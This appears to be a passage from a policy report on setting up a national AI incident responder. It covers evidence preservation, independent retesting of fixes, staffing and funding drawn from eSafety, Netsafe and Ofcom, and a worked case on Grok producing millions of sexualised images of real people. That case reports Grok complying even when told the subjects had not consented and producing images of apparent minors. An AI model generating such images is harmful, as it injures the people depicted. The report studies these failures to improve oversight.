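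This encourages candour because a pilot can admit to misreading an instrument without giving evidence against himself. The same protection might persuade an engineer to admit that she noticed a fault before release and did not press the point. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and security lessons second in importance among ways to improve AI security. The ranking shows demand for such systems, but not that they would work.

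An enforcement investigation gives a company reasons to say as little as the law allows. The company's lawyers will check every answer, and staff may avoid writing down their suspicions. But a regulator can use enforcement against a company that doesn't want to cooperate. Enforcement can also reward honesty to some extent. Wheelahan approved the X settlement partly because other companies may be more willing to admit breaches if courts usually accept agreed penalties.

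Aviation may be too optimistic a model for AI. Air accident investigators can recover the wreckage and the flight recorders, so they do not have to rely on the airline's honesty. An AI investigator may depend on the developer for nearly all the evidence. Airlines also have an interest in avoiding crashes, whereas a developer might make money from a chatbot that harms some of its users. If blame were never possible, some victims would reasonably feel that the investigation had protected the company.

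Ofcom's inquiry into X, opened over Grok, produced something between the two. While analysing the evidence, Ofcom found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography. X fixed the fault at once, and Ofcom then stopped pursuing that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says only that the problem arose under "specific conditions", so another platform could not use the description to look for the same flaw. A no-blame investigator would normally publish that detail once it was safe.

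An AI responder should probably keep the two kinds of investigation separate but let them share physical and digital evidence. What an engineer tells the safety investigators should not be usable to punish that engineer, unless the engineer lied or acted deliberately. Logs and test results should be available to both sides because they existed before investigators asked any questions. Otherwise a company could shield damaging records by giving them to the safety investigators first.

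### Preserving the evidence and testing the fix

The developer should have a duty to preserve evidence as soon as it learns of a possible serious incident, without waiting for a letter from the responder. It would suspend automatic deletion for the affected accounts and keep a working copy of the model, its instructions and its filters. Cloud providers and companies that run products on the model should have the same duty once someone notifies them. The duty should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the responder renews it, so that companies do not keep private conversations indefinitely.

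The penalty for destroying evidence has to be at least as large as the penalty for what the evidence might prove. If a company faces a fine of $10 million for a dangerous release and $500,000 for deleting the logs, it has a financial reason to delete them.

Testing the repair also requires the working copy. A developer may believe it has fixed a fault when it has only blocked the wording in the original complaint. An independent tester should first reproduce the failure on the old version, to show that the test can detect it. The tester should then try the same requests on the new version, followed by variations the developer has not seen, and check that harmless uses still work.

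A rare fault requires many attempts. If a model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent attempts is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a fault appears once in 1,000 attempts, 100 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and 3,000 tests would miss it about 5% of the time. A product that handles a million such requests a day would fail about 1,000 times daily. Even 3,000 clean results would not rule out that a determined attacker could succeed, because an attacker searches for wording that triggers the fault instead of trying requests at random.

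Outsiders can do some of this testing without legal powers. Reuters prompted Grok and found that it still made sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented. But outsiders can test only the public version, and a developer could block their accounts. The responder should be able to require access for a tester that the developer does not choose. It should let the developer see the results before publication, in case they reveal a way round the safeguards. The tester should repeat the tests after the next major update, because retraining a model can bring back an old fault.

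## Staffing, paying for and overseeing the responder

An AI incident responder needs staff who can calm a distressed caller and others who can question a developer's engineers, and it may need both at any hour. eSafety, Netsafe and Ofcom each found staff and funding in a different way. These choices affect how fast an agency can start, who can put pressure on it and whom it can hire.

### Three ways to pay for the work

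eSafety is an independent office inside ACMA, which employs its staff and supplies some corporate services. The eSafety Commissioner (2025) planned for an average of 242 staff in 2025–26. The office spent A$66.6 million in 2024–25, according to ACMA's *Additional Estimates Statement*, and has A$70.0 million for 2026–27. MLex (2026) reported that the May budget cut its funding by about A$330,000, which a spokesperson called marginal.

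ACMA's *Entity resources and planned performance* forecasts that eSafety's funding will fall to A$58.1 million in 2027–28 and A$54.5 million in 2028–29, which is 22% below the current year. The real figures will probably be higher, because governments often renew temporary funding late. In February, for example, the forecast for 2026–27 was A$63.9 million, and the May budget added A$6.1 million, for that year only, for work on gender-based violence and child sexual abuse. But eSafety can't safely offer someone a permanent job on money that may not arrive. These forecasts also predate the Digital Duty of Care Act, which gives eSafety more work.

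Netsafe is funded by contracts and grants that typically last one to five years. In the year to June 2025 it had revenue of NZ$6.9 million and spent NZ$7.3 million. The Ministry of Justice supplied 54% of its revenue and the Ministry of Education another 25%. Wages and salaries came to NZ$4.4 million, enough for about 55 full-time staff if average pay was NZ$80,000. Netsafe says that no funder directs its work. That may well be true of individual cases, but the government decides whether to reappoint Netsafe as the approved agency, and Netsafe takes sponsorship from industry. It also came third in a grant competition run by Meta, whose platforms it asks to remove material. An AI responder should not take money that a developer is free to withhold.

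Online services with at least £250 million a year in qualifying worldwide revenue now have to pay for Ofcom's online safety work, unless they earn very little in Britain. Before the rules took effect, Ofcom funded this work with income from radio spectrum licences, and it will recover the cost from industry later. In 2023 it expected to spend £169 million on preparing and introducing the regime by March 2025, according to the National Audit Office. That is more than twice eSafety's yearly budget at recent exchange rates, though Ofcom had many more companies to prepare for.

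| | Office inside another agency (eSafety) | Charity on contract (Netsafe) | Established regulator (Ofcom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up speed | Months, because the host already has payroll, offices and computers | Fastest, if a suitable charity exists | Quick to hire, but a large new set of rules takes years |
| Independence | Strong on cases, weak on budget and staffing | Depends on contracts and reappointment | Steadier income, but companies may fight over the fees |
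| Specialist skill | Limited by the host's pay scales | Good at helping callers, with little money for engineers | Large enough to share engineers, economists and lawyers |

The Australian office opened in July 2015, about three months after Parliament passed the law creating it. It opened quickly partly because its first complaint scheme covered only the bullying of children. British ministers confirmed Ofcom as the online safety regulator in December 2020, but the first main duties on platforms became enforceable only in March 2025. Most of that delay came from the time Parliament took and the amount of guidance Ofcom had to write, so choosing an experienced regulator does not guarantee a quick start.

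Rickard's review recommended that Australia replace the single Commissioner with a commission of several members and recover the regulator's costs from industry. A commission would make the agency less dependent on one person's judgement and less exposed when critics focus on that person. It would also be slower to act at night, so an AI responder with several members would need a rule letting any one of them sign a short emergency order.

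Fees make sense for AI too, but there are few developers. If three companies paid most of the fees, one merger or withdrawal from the market could leave the responder short of money. A developer that gives away open-weight models might have almost no revenue to charge, yet create plenty of work for the responder. A public grant should therefore pay for the responder's basic staff, and a levy on developers should pay for the rest. The levy should not rise with the number of incidents a company reports, or companies would save money by reporting fewer.

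### A rough staffing calculation

In late 2025 eSafety was receiving complaints at a rate of about 46,000 a year. It does not publish how many of its 242 staff deal with them. If half do, and each works 1,500 hours a year after leave, illness and training, they have about four hours per complaint. If only a quarter do, they have about two. The time must vary widely between a web address that an analyst can check in minutes and a bullying case that involves a school.

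Complaints have also grown much faster than the budget. Total spending was about A$2,000 per complaint in 2024–25 and would be about A$1,500 at the later rate of complaints. These figures overstate the cost of handling a complaint, because total spending also covers education, court cases and the social media age limit.

It would be easy to apply the four hours to AI. A responder that received 5,000 public reports a year would need about 13 people. (The hundred invented reports a week discussed earlier needed three people, but only to decide which ones to pursue. Somebody also has to answer the callers, contact companies and keep records.)

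The trouble is that serious AI incidents will be rare and each one could absorb a whole team for weeks. Staffing then depends on how many happen at once. Suppose that twelve serious incidents a year arrive at random and each occupies one team for a month. The average number under way is *m* = 1, and the chance of finding exactly *k* under way on a given day is:

chance of *k* incidents = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

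With one team, the responder would have no serious incidents to handle 37% of the time and more incidents than teams 26% of the time. A second team would cut that shortfall to 8% of the time, or about 29 days a year, and a third would cut it to 2%. A manager who looked only at the average number of incidents would hire one team and miss the shortfall. The formula assumes that incidents are unrelated, but a fault in one widely used model could cause several at once, which would make the shortfall worse.

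Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or nearly six people, regardless of the number of incidents.

| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | 5,000 a year at four hours each | 13 |
| Duty desk | Two people at all times | 12 |
| Serious incidents | Two teams of eight | 16 |
| Law and contact with other countries | A guess | 8 |
| Management, computer systems and publication | A guess | 11 |
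| Total | | 60 |

eSafety's budget works out at about A$290,000 per member of staff, including everything it buys. Sixty people at that rate would cost A$17 million a year. If 20 of them were specialists who each cost A$200,000 more, the total would be about A$21 million, or three-tenths of what eSafety spends. A smaller country could halve this by sharing a duty desk with its cybersecurity agency. I would not trust any of these numbers to within a third, but the shape matters more than the total: less than a quarter of the staff would be reading reports from the public.

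### Surge, pay and distress

eSafety's surges are partly predictable. Cyberbullying complaints rise in school terms and fall in the holidays, so managers can plan leave around them. Its 2025 plan lists too few resources for its growing duties among its main risks, and relies partly on moving staff between teams. A year later, ACMA and eSafety Commissioner's *Corporate plan 2026–27* (2026) made managing workload a priority, in response to a staff survey.

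Moving staff around works when the jobs are similar. An investigator of image-based abuse can help with cyberbullying in a busy week, but cannot work out why an AI agent exceeded its permissions. For the 29 days a year when two teams are not enough, the responder needs a reserve of outside specialists with contracts and security clearances already in place. It should also check them for conflicts of interest before an incident, because many of the best will have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

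Pay is the harder problem. eSafety's staff work under ACMA's enterprise agreement, which sets pay for a general communications regulator, while AI companies pay experienced engineers several times a normal public salary. The responder won't match that, but it can offer fixed terms of two or three years, unusual work and a separate pay scale for perhaps 20 posts. Former staff should have to wait before representing a developer in a case against the responder. A long wait would put off good applicants, so six months to a year seems about right.

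A government should not expect to gain the technical skills it needs simply by assigning AI incidents to an existing online-harm regulator, since even one of the most experienced of these regulators still wants more of them. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that Julie Inman Grant, marking ten years as eSafety Commissioner, called for regulators to build stronger technical capabilities and gain powers to examine platforms and AI systems independently. She argued that regulators cannot tell from company policies and assurances whether safeguards work.

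Some of the work also harms the people who do it. In 2024–25, 85% of complaints about illegal and restricted content concerned child sexual abuse, child abuse or paedophile activity. eSafety lists injury to its staff as a key risk and has protocols to limit vicarious trauma, the distress from repeated exposure to other people's suffering. But in August 2025, ten years after it opened, it was still finalising its wellbeing framework. It now plans to use AI to reduce what staff have to see, while keeping a person involved in handling complaints.

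An AI responder would probably see fewer such images, but its staff would read long conversations between chatbots and people who later killed themselves. Software can blur a picture, but it is much less useful when an investigator has to read every word to find out where the safeguards failed. The responder should rotate people off these cases, have two people share the reading and pay for counselling from the first day.

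### Success rates and what they leave out

ACMA and eSafety report high success rates for three of eSafety's schemes in 2024–25. Each rate has a different denominator.

| Scheme | Published rate | Share of what? | As a share of all complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child cyberbullying | 90.3% | 848 complaints in which eSafety contacted a platform | 22% (766 of 3,406) |
| Intimate images | 96.2% | Cases in which action was finalised, number not given | Unknown |
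| Adult abuse | 78% | 218 complaint notifications | About 5% (roughly 170 of 3,642) |

Both the high and low figures are correct. The 90.3% shows that contacting a platform usually works. The 22% is closer to what a parent wants to know before filling in the complaint form, but it understates eSafety's effort, because some of the other complaints concerned posts that had already disappeared or fell short of the legal test, and investigators settled some matters through schools.

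For intimate images, the 96.2% success rate is almost impossible to interpret without knowing in how many complaints eSafety finalised action. eSafety received 6,596 complaints by its own count. If it finalised action in 6,000 of them, 88% of all complaints had a successful outcome. If it finalised action in 2,000, the share is 29%. "Successful" also covers referrals to the police as well as removals, and the image may still be online after a referral.

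A success rate based on contacts with platforms can reward a regulator for avoiding hard cases. Suppose that eSafety had skipped its 50 hardest cyberbullying cases, and that ten of them would have succeeded. Its success rate would have risen from 90.3% to 94.7%, but ten fewer children would have got help. There is no evidence that eSafety did this, but a target of 80% gives managers a reason to consider it.

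Of the three, only adult abuse missed that target, by a handful of notifications. eSafety partly blames growing resistance from some foreign platforms, which had cut their safety teams and policies. The following year it changed the measure to count complaints in which it took "action", which under the 2025–26 definition could include finalising the complaint. The latest plan lists actions more specifically, but for adult abuse they still include referring someone to a support service or telling them how to report the post to the platform.

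eSafety had a fair reason for the change. "Successful" implied removal, which is often impossible, and the old measure ignored a lot of useful work. Advice can help a frightened person even if the post stays up. But the target is still 80%, and it has become far easier to meet. In May 2026 ACMA's budget document recorded the adult measure as on track. In the second half of 2025, eSafety had sent platforms only 69 requests, notifications and notices about adult abuse, against 2,666 complaints. If at least 80% of those complaints led to action, nearly all of it must have been something other than approaching a platform.

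Netsafe's figures on speed are more useful than its 95% resolution rate. It completed 97.75% of complaints under the Act within 15 days, taking 7.4 business days on average, and 80.8% of users were satisfied. These figures are a good measure of the service, though they don't measure whether the abuse stopped.

### Evidence that harm fell

The simplest improvement would be for the responder to contact a random sample of complainants three months later and ask whether the material had returned or the abuse had moved to another platform. Some would not answer, and the worst affected might be the least likely to, so the responder should publish the response rate with the results.

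The time that material stays online is another good measure, because it matters to victims. Netsafe says that child sexual abuse material stays up for an average of 2.5 days in countries with an INHOPE hotline and 28 days in countries without one. Hotlines may not cause all of the difference, because countries with hotlines probably also have better-resourced police and more cooperative hosting companies.

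To separate the responder's effect from everything else, someone needs a comparison. Suppose that testers send the same harmful requests to two similar AI products before and after the responder acts against one of them. The first goes from complying with 40% of requests to 10%, and the second from 40% to 30%. The effect of the intervention is the extra fall:

(40 − 10) − (40 − 30) = 20 percentage points

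The first product improved by 30 points, but it would probably have improved by about 10 anyway. This calculation assumes that the two products would otherwise have changed in the same way. A developer that hears about its rival's trouble may quietly fix its own product, in which case the calculation understates what the responder achieved.

Even a large fall in one product's failures would not prove that fewer people were hurt, because users may switch to another tool. A national survey that asks the same questions each year would detect some of the harm from those other tools, but it would be useless for rare disasters. If a country expects one serious cyberattack by an AI agent every five years, three years without one are only weak evidence that anyone prevented an attack. For such events, the responder can measure its readiness by running unannounced exercises and publishing how long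 it took to reach the right engineer.

### Who checks the agency

Merits review is the strongest protection for someone affected by a particular decision. A tribunal considers the matter afresh and can replace the decision, whereas a court reviewing legality decides only whether the agency stayed within the law. Merits review in the Baumgarten case exposed a practice that nobody outside eSafety had examined, but it took months.

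Parliament can examine a regulator's overall record. The Senate committee that examined the Australian Government's duty of care bill in November 2026 included Henderson, one of eSafety's most persistent critics. Hostile questioners are useful because agencies rarely volunteer their worst figures. But politicians tend to ask about the case in that week's news, and few will ask why an agency changed the denominator it uses to calculate a rate.

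Auditors are better placed to ask that. Netsafe's auditor checks its accounts, and Australia's Auditor-General audits ACMA's accounts, which include eSafety's spending. A financial audit shows how the money was spent. A responder also needs a regular performance audit, in which an outsider calculates the success rate from a sample of closed case files.

Freedom of information requests have filled many of the gaps. They produced the most detailed figures on eSafety's notices. Netsafe received 66 requests for information in the year to June 2025, up from 28, and answered 60 of them on time. For AI incidents, though, security concerns will often prevent disclosure. The same problem arises with intelligence agencies, so Australia gives an independent inspector-general access to their secret records. An AI responder should have an inspector with the same access, who can tell the public whether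 the secrecy was justified.

### Overreach and delay

Critics accuse these agencies of both overreaching and being too slow. The Baumgarten case supports the first complaint, and eSafety's three-year wait for a penalty against X supports the second.

The two complaints can be reconciled. Informal requests are faster than formal penalties because fewer people check them, so staff under pressure will use them even where the law gives them no power. Adding safeguards only to formal orders would push even more work into informal requests. Removing safeguards to speed things up would leave people like Baumgarten with less protection. The better remedy is to make the formal route quick enough to use, as the seven-day orders proposed earlier would.

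Outsiders mostly argue from a few cases that are famous because they went badly. Regular figures on reviews and delays would be a fairer test of both complaints.

### Where to put the responder

In most countries, the best place for the responder is probably an independent office inside an established public body, like Australia's eSafety but with three changes. The head of the office should choose its staff and set pay for technical posts. Its core budget should be fixed for five years. It should also have an emergency reserve that it can spend without first asking a minister, as long as it reports to parliament afterwards.

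Which agency hosts the responder matters less than those terms, but some hosts have drawbacks. An online-harm regulator writes good public reports and has lawyers who know the platforms, but it could neglect urgent incident work whenever a scandal about children and social media occupies the agency. A cybersecurity agency already has staff on duty overnight and people who investigate intrusions. But it may be close to the intelligence services, which would make it reluctant to publish and harder for a worried employee of a foreign developer to approach.

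An AI safety institute has the scarcest skills. Australia is setting one up, and other countries already have them. But institutes often depend on developers voluntarily letting them test models, and a developer might share less with a body that could order it to withdraw a product the next day. I would keep the legal powers out of the institute and let the responder borrow the institute's testers under a standing agreement. Both bodies will want the same dozen people during a crisis, so the agreement has to settle who gets them.

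A country that can afford only a few posts could reasonably house the responder in its communications regulator and put the duty desk at the cybersecurity agency. A charity such as Netsafe could run the public helpline on a long contract. The charity should not have the power to give orders, because its income depends on staying on good terms with the people who renew its contracts.

### What to publish

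Every quarter, the responder should publish one table that follows reports from arrival to outcome, using the same period and definitions throughout:

- reports received, and how many concerned the same incident
- incidents assessed, and how many met the threshold for formal powers
- requests and orders sent, and how many the company followed
- cases in which someone checked that the harm had stopped, and in how many it had
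- the median time from first report to that point, and the time for the slowest tenth
- decisions that a court or tribunal reviewed, and how many it changed

That table lets readers choose their own denominator. Small numbers may identify a victim or a company under investigation, so the responder will sometimes have to delay publishing a row or combine it with another. The responder should also publish its staff numbers, its unfilled technical posts, and its spending on incidents separately from its spending on education. Figures like these would have made the staffing calculation above much less of a guess.

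Definitions will have to change as AI changes. When they do, the responder should report the old and new measures side by side for two years. If eSafety had done that in 2025–26, readers could have seen how much of the improvement in its adult abuse figures came from helping more people rather than from counting differently.

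## A worked case: regulators and the sexualised images made with Grok

In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok, X's own AI product, to make sexualised images. Online-harm regulators rarely deal with harmful material made by a platform's own AI product. X restricted Grok about two weeks after the misuse surged. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January 2026 and almost eleven months later had still not said whether X broke the law.

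### From the first images to the first investigations

In late December, a user on X could reply to someone else's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok's own account would post the result in public under the original. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger told Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another asked for something skimpier. She and her friends reported the images to X and never got a reply.

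The misuse is hard to date. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, counts from 29 December, when X launched the feature. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) sampled 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, and 53% showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini.

The surge dates from 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, fourteen times as many.

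The table lists what regulators and companies did next. xAI is the company that makes Grok, and it owned X at the time.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Power used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 January | eSafety | Informal alert to X about one image | The image came down |
| 5 January | Ofcom | Informal contact, with a reply due by 9 January | Unknown, because Ofcom has not released the exchange |
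| 8–9 January | X | Its own decision to limit Grok's image feature on X to paying users | Far fewer images |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia | National blocks on Grok | Local users lost access unless they had a VPN; both countries later lifted the blocks |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Formal investigation of X | Binding requests for information followed |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Investigation of xAI, then a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January | X announced its wider restriction on the day the investigation opened |
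| 14 January | X | Its own decision to stop Grok's account showing real people in revealing clothing | Grok ignored most such requests on X, but its app and website stayed open |
| January | eSafety | Formal investigation of xAI | eSafety asked X and xAI for information |
| 26 January | European Commission | Investigation of X under the Digital Services Act | No decision by early December |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Investigation of X and xAI over personal data | Covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it |

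Public complaints gave the regulators very little warning. According to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), the agency received three complaints about intimate images made with Grok between 2 and 6 January. Two of the images were gone by the time staff looked. Its illegal content team received another 18 complaints about Grok between late November and mid-January, and none of the material it could check was serious enough to count as class 1. eSafety therefore received 21 complaints in a period when Grok posted millions of images. Ofcom received 11 complaints in four weeks, which gave no clearer warning.

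Bouchaud did much better with public data. He gathered a sample on 2 January, used an AI model to classify the images, checked 100 by hand and published the study on 5 January, the day Ofcom first contacted X. An AI incident responder could do the same every week for any product whose output is public. The method would not have worked on Grok's app, where only the user sees the result.

### What the figure of 6,700 an hour counted

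Gomez and colleagues credit their figure of about 6,700 images an hour "at peak" to AI Forensics, which published Bouchaud's report, but that report contains no hourly rate. The figure comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose analysis Bloomberg published on 7 January.

Oh counted the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone. They averaged about 6,700 an hour, while the other leading websites for such images averaged 79.

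The figure is an average for one day, and it was probably not the peak, because two wider counts give higher averages over longer periods.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh | 5–6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
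| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of adults and children | About 3 million | 11,400 |

Oh may have seen only some of the images. She calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. If that share held on the day she studied, then by her count Grok was posting about 7,900 images of all kinds an hour. But Conger and colleagues counted 4.4 million images, an average of more than 20,000 an hour.

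The counts also use different definitions of "sexualised". Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was 41%. The CCDH included people in swimwear and found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000, or 65%, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

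The CCDH extrapolated its best-known estimate, of about 23,000 sexualised images of children, from 101 images in that sample, each representing about 230 images on X. With a count that small, the true figure could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, and judging a person's age from a picture adds more error.

None of these counts measured consent. The CCDH cautioned that it had not looked at the original photos or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The three million figure is therefore not a count of victims or crimes. Consent was probably rare, though. Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies calling on Grok were to someone else's post, although that includes replies from people who only wanted a question answered.

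Even by the lowest figure, Grok was making sexualised images of people at more than eighty times the rate of the specialist sites. A regulator should therefore have treated the images as a cluster with one cause instead of assessing them one at a time.

### What stopped the images

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated Bouchaud's measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. The total number of images had already dropped when X limited the feature to paying users. Most of the improvement on X had therefore happened by the day X announced its wider restriction.

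Formal powers can't have been the direct cause, because by 14 January none of eSafety, Ofcom or the European Commission had fined X over the images or ordered it to change the tool. The Commission opened its case twelve days later. The threat of those powers may still have mattered a good deal.

Public anger alone did not work in the first week. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's growth and features. But the anger also pushed governments to act, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate causes.

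The timing best fits the explanation that informal contact from Ofcom prompted X to act. Ofcom wanted an answer by 9 January, and X introduced its first restriction on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. But several other governments were making demands and threats in the same days. A member of the public asked Ofcom for the records of its contact with X, but Ofcom said the law barred it from releasing them, so outsiders cannot tell whether X was responding to Ofcom or to pressure from elsewhere.

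The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came after the first restriction and before the second, so they could explain only the second.

The same company ran Grok's app and website and left them open, but comparing them with X can't show whether public pressure or fear of Ofcom drove its decisions. AI Forensics found that the app and website could produce far more explicit images than Grok's account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January it was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. We would expect this if the company was responding to public pressure, because images made in the app were not on show, and also if it feared Ofcom, because British law covers X but mostly does not cover the app.

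The evidence supports only the conclusion that pressure from many sources worked within about a week, before any of the three regulators used a binding order. Nobody can tell how much each source contributed, and a responder should not assume that the next company will give way as quickly.

The delay still did a lot of harm. X introduced its first restriction three days after Ofcom's message, and if Grok's output matched the averages in the table, it made between 480,000 and 820,000 more sexualised images in that time. A short interim order of the kind proposed earlier could have suspended only the editing of real people's photos, with very little effect on other users. Bouchaud's findings, which were public on 5 January, would have been enough evidence for such a narrow order.

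Restricting the tool also did not remove existing images. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

### Where the laws fell short

eSafety's alert worked, in that one image came down. At 8,300 images an hour, though, Grok needed less than six hours to make as many images as eSafety now receives complaints in a year. Hash matching would not have helped much either, because a new image has no fingerprint on any list. The Star quotes an influencer who said that websites had finally started taking down fake nudes of her when Grok set off a new flood of them.

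A regulator therefore has to reach the tool, and each of the main laws had a different gap.

Britain's Online Safety Act left a gap around the chatbot itself. The Act regulates services where users encounter each other's content, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom explained on 3 February that a chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it lets people talk only to the chatbot, does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that does not meet all three conditions is covered only in part.

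| What Grok does | Does the Online Safety Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Posts an edited photo publicly on X | Yes, X has duties to prevent and remove illegal content |
| Makes an image in its own app that other users of the app can see | Yes, as content that users share |
| Makes a pornographic image for one user in private | Only the duty to check that the user is an adult |
| Makes any other image for one user in private, without searching the internet | No |
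| Makes an image in private, which the user then posts on X | Only once it is on X |

If a man uses the app to make a pornographic fake of a colleague, the Act requires the provider to check that he is over 18, but not that she agreed. Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, but it was still considering a case against xAI over age checks.

Australia had nearly the opposite gap. The industry standard that eSafety is enforcing against xAI covers making illegal material as well as spreading it, so it applies to the tool itself. But the standard deals with child sexual exploitation and similar material. When the victim is an adult, eSafety can seek the removal of a particular image but has no power under the standard to make the company fix the tool that produced it. In late January, eSafety was still pursuing both the xAI case and an older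 investigation into the amount of child sexual exploitation material on X.

eSafety had tried to ask about Grok before any of this happened. An earlier notice to X included questions about Grok's safeguards against pro-terror material. X challenged the notice, and the tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

The EU's Digital Services Act looks better suited to the problem, because it makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. But each platform writes its own assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, its decision would stop other platforms from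 leaving an AI product out of their assessments.

American law offered little immediate help. The Take It Down Act did not require platforms to remove images on request until May. Bloomberg Law's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) noted on 19 January that the tool was still running in the United States with limited government intervention.

A law for AI incidents should avoid all these gaps by placing the duty on whoever operates the tool, regardless of where the output appears or how old the victim is.

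### What lawmakers changed

Britain acted first, making it a crime from 6 February 2026 to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Parliament had passed the offence in 2025, so ministers only had to bring it into force. The offence closes part of the gap around private images, because the man in the example above now commits a crime even if he never shares the picture.

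But the offence is aimed at the person who types the prompt. Musk also favoured that approach, and said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is hard to enforce because there are so many suspects. About 8,500 users requested the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample. Not all of those requests were illegal, but the sample was less than half a percent of what Grok posted in the surge. Police could prosecute a few of these people as a warning, but they could not have stopped the surge that way.

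Britain's other changes, the 48-hour removal limit and Ofcom's demand for hash matching, deal with images after someone has posted them.

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act goes further on paper. Its September draft includes a power to remove tools made mainly to create fake nudes. That power suits the specialist sites, but Grok also answers questions and writes code, so a company could easily argue that Grok's main purpose is something else. For a general chatbot, eSafety would have to rely on the broader duty of care.

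The EU regulated the tool itself. Since 2 December the AI Act has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making this material, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Of these changes, only this one would clearly have applied to Grok's app in January.

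NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day into the ban, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU. That is far too soon to judge the ban, but regulators will clearly have to pursue these sites one by one.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced the ones it had. I think that is partly right, because the Commission's case against X had been open for ten months when the ban took effect, and a second law will not speed it up. But the duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms, and most of the specialist sites are far too small to be covered. Compliance with the ban is also simpler to check, since testing whether a system makes fake nudes can take an investigator an afternoon, while deciding whether a company managed a risk adequately can take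 a year.

### Eleven months without a finding

Ofcom moved quickly at first, opening a formal investigation seven days after its first message. On 3 February it said such cases typically take months. On 14 October it dropped, at least temporarily, the part of the case about children and pornography so it could concentrate on illegal content. It said then that it was still gathering evidence and aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. By early December it had not issued a provisional decision.

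Ofcom's defence is that a fair process, in which X can respond to a provisional decision, makes the final decision stand up to challenge. It also said that blocking a site in the UK could affect freedom of expression, and that the law sets a high bar for asking a court to order a block.

This defence deserves more sympathy than it usually gets. X spent more than two years contesting a fine of A$610,500 from eSafety, and a penalty from Ofcom could be a thousand times larger. X's lawyers would look for any step Ofcom had skipped, and a decision overturned on appeal would be worse than a late one.

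Vergnolle's reply is aimed at the European Commission, but it applies just as well to Ofcom. Child sexual abuse material is the most clearly illegal kind of content. If regulators can't enforce the law here, they are unlikely to do so for disinformation or addictive design, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which suggests that some of the failings were fairly obvious.

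Both arguments have merit because they concern different decisions. A large fine needs a slow and careful process, but a ruling on one narrow question should take less time. Ofcom could have asked from the start whether X properly assessed the risk of Grok's image feature before offering it to British users. The answer depends mainly on documents. A company only has to send Ofcom its risk assessment if asked, and Ofcom has refused to say whether X sent one. But Ofcom could have demanded the assessment in January and issued a provisional decision on that point by the spring, leaving the rest for later. In the same period, it negotiated separate commitments from X on hate and terrorist content in about five months, so it can move faster when it narrows the task.

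The lack of a finding matters because X chose its restrictions voluntarily and could relax them at any time without breaching an Ofcom order. The restrictions also had gaps from the start. In January, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that a later investigation found such material still on the service.

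A responder should therefore have retested Grok every month after January, on X and in the app, and published the share of harmful requests that succeeded. It could have done this without finding that anyone had broken the law.

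## A second worked case: AI agents that got out of test environments

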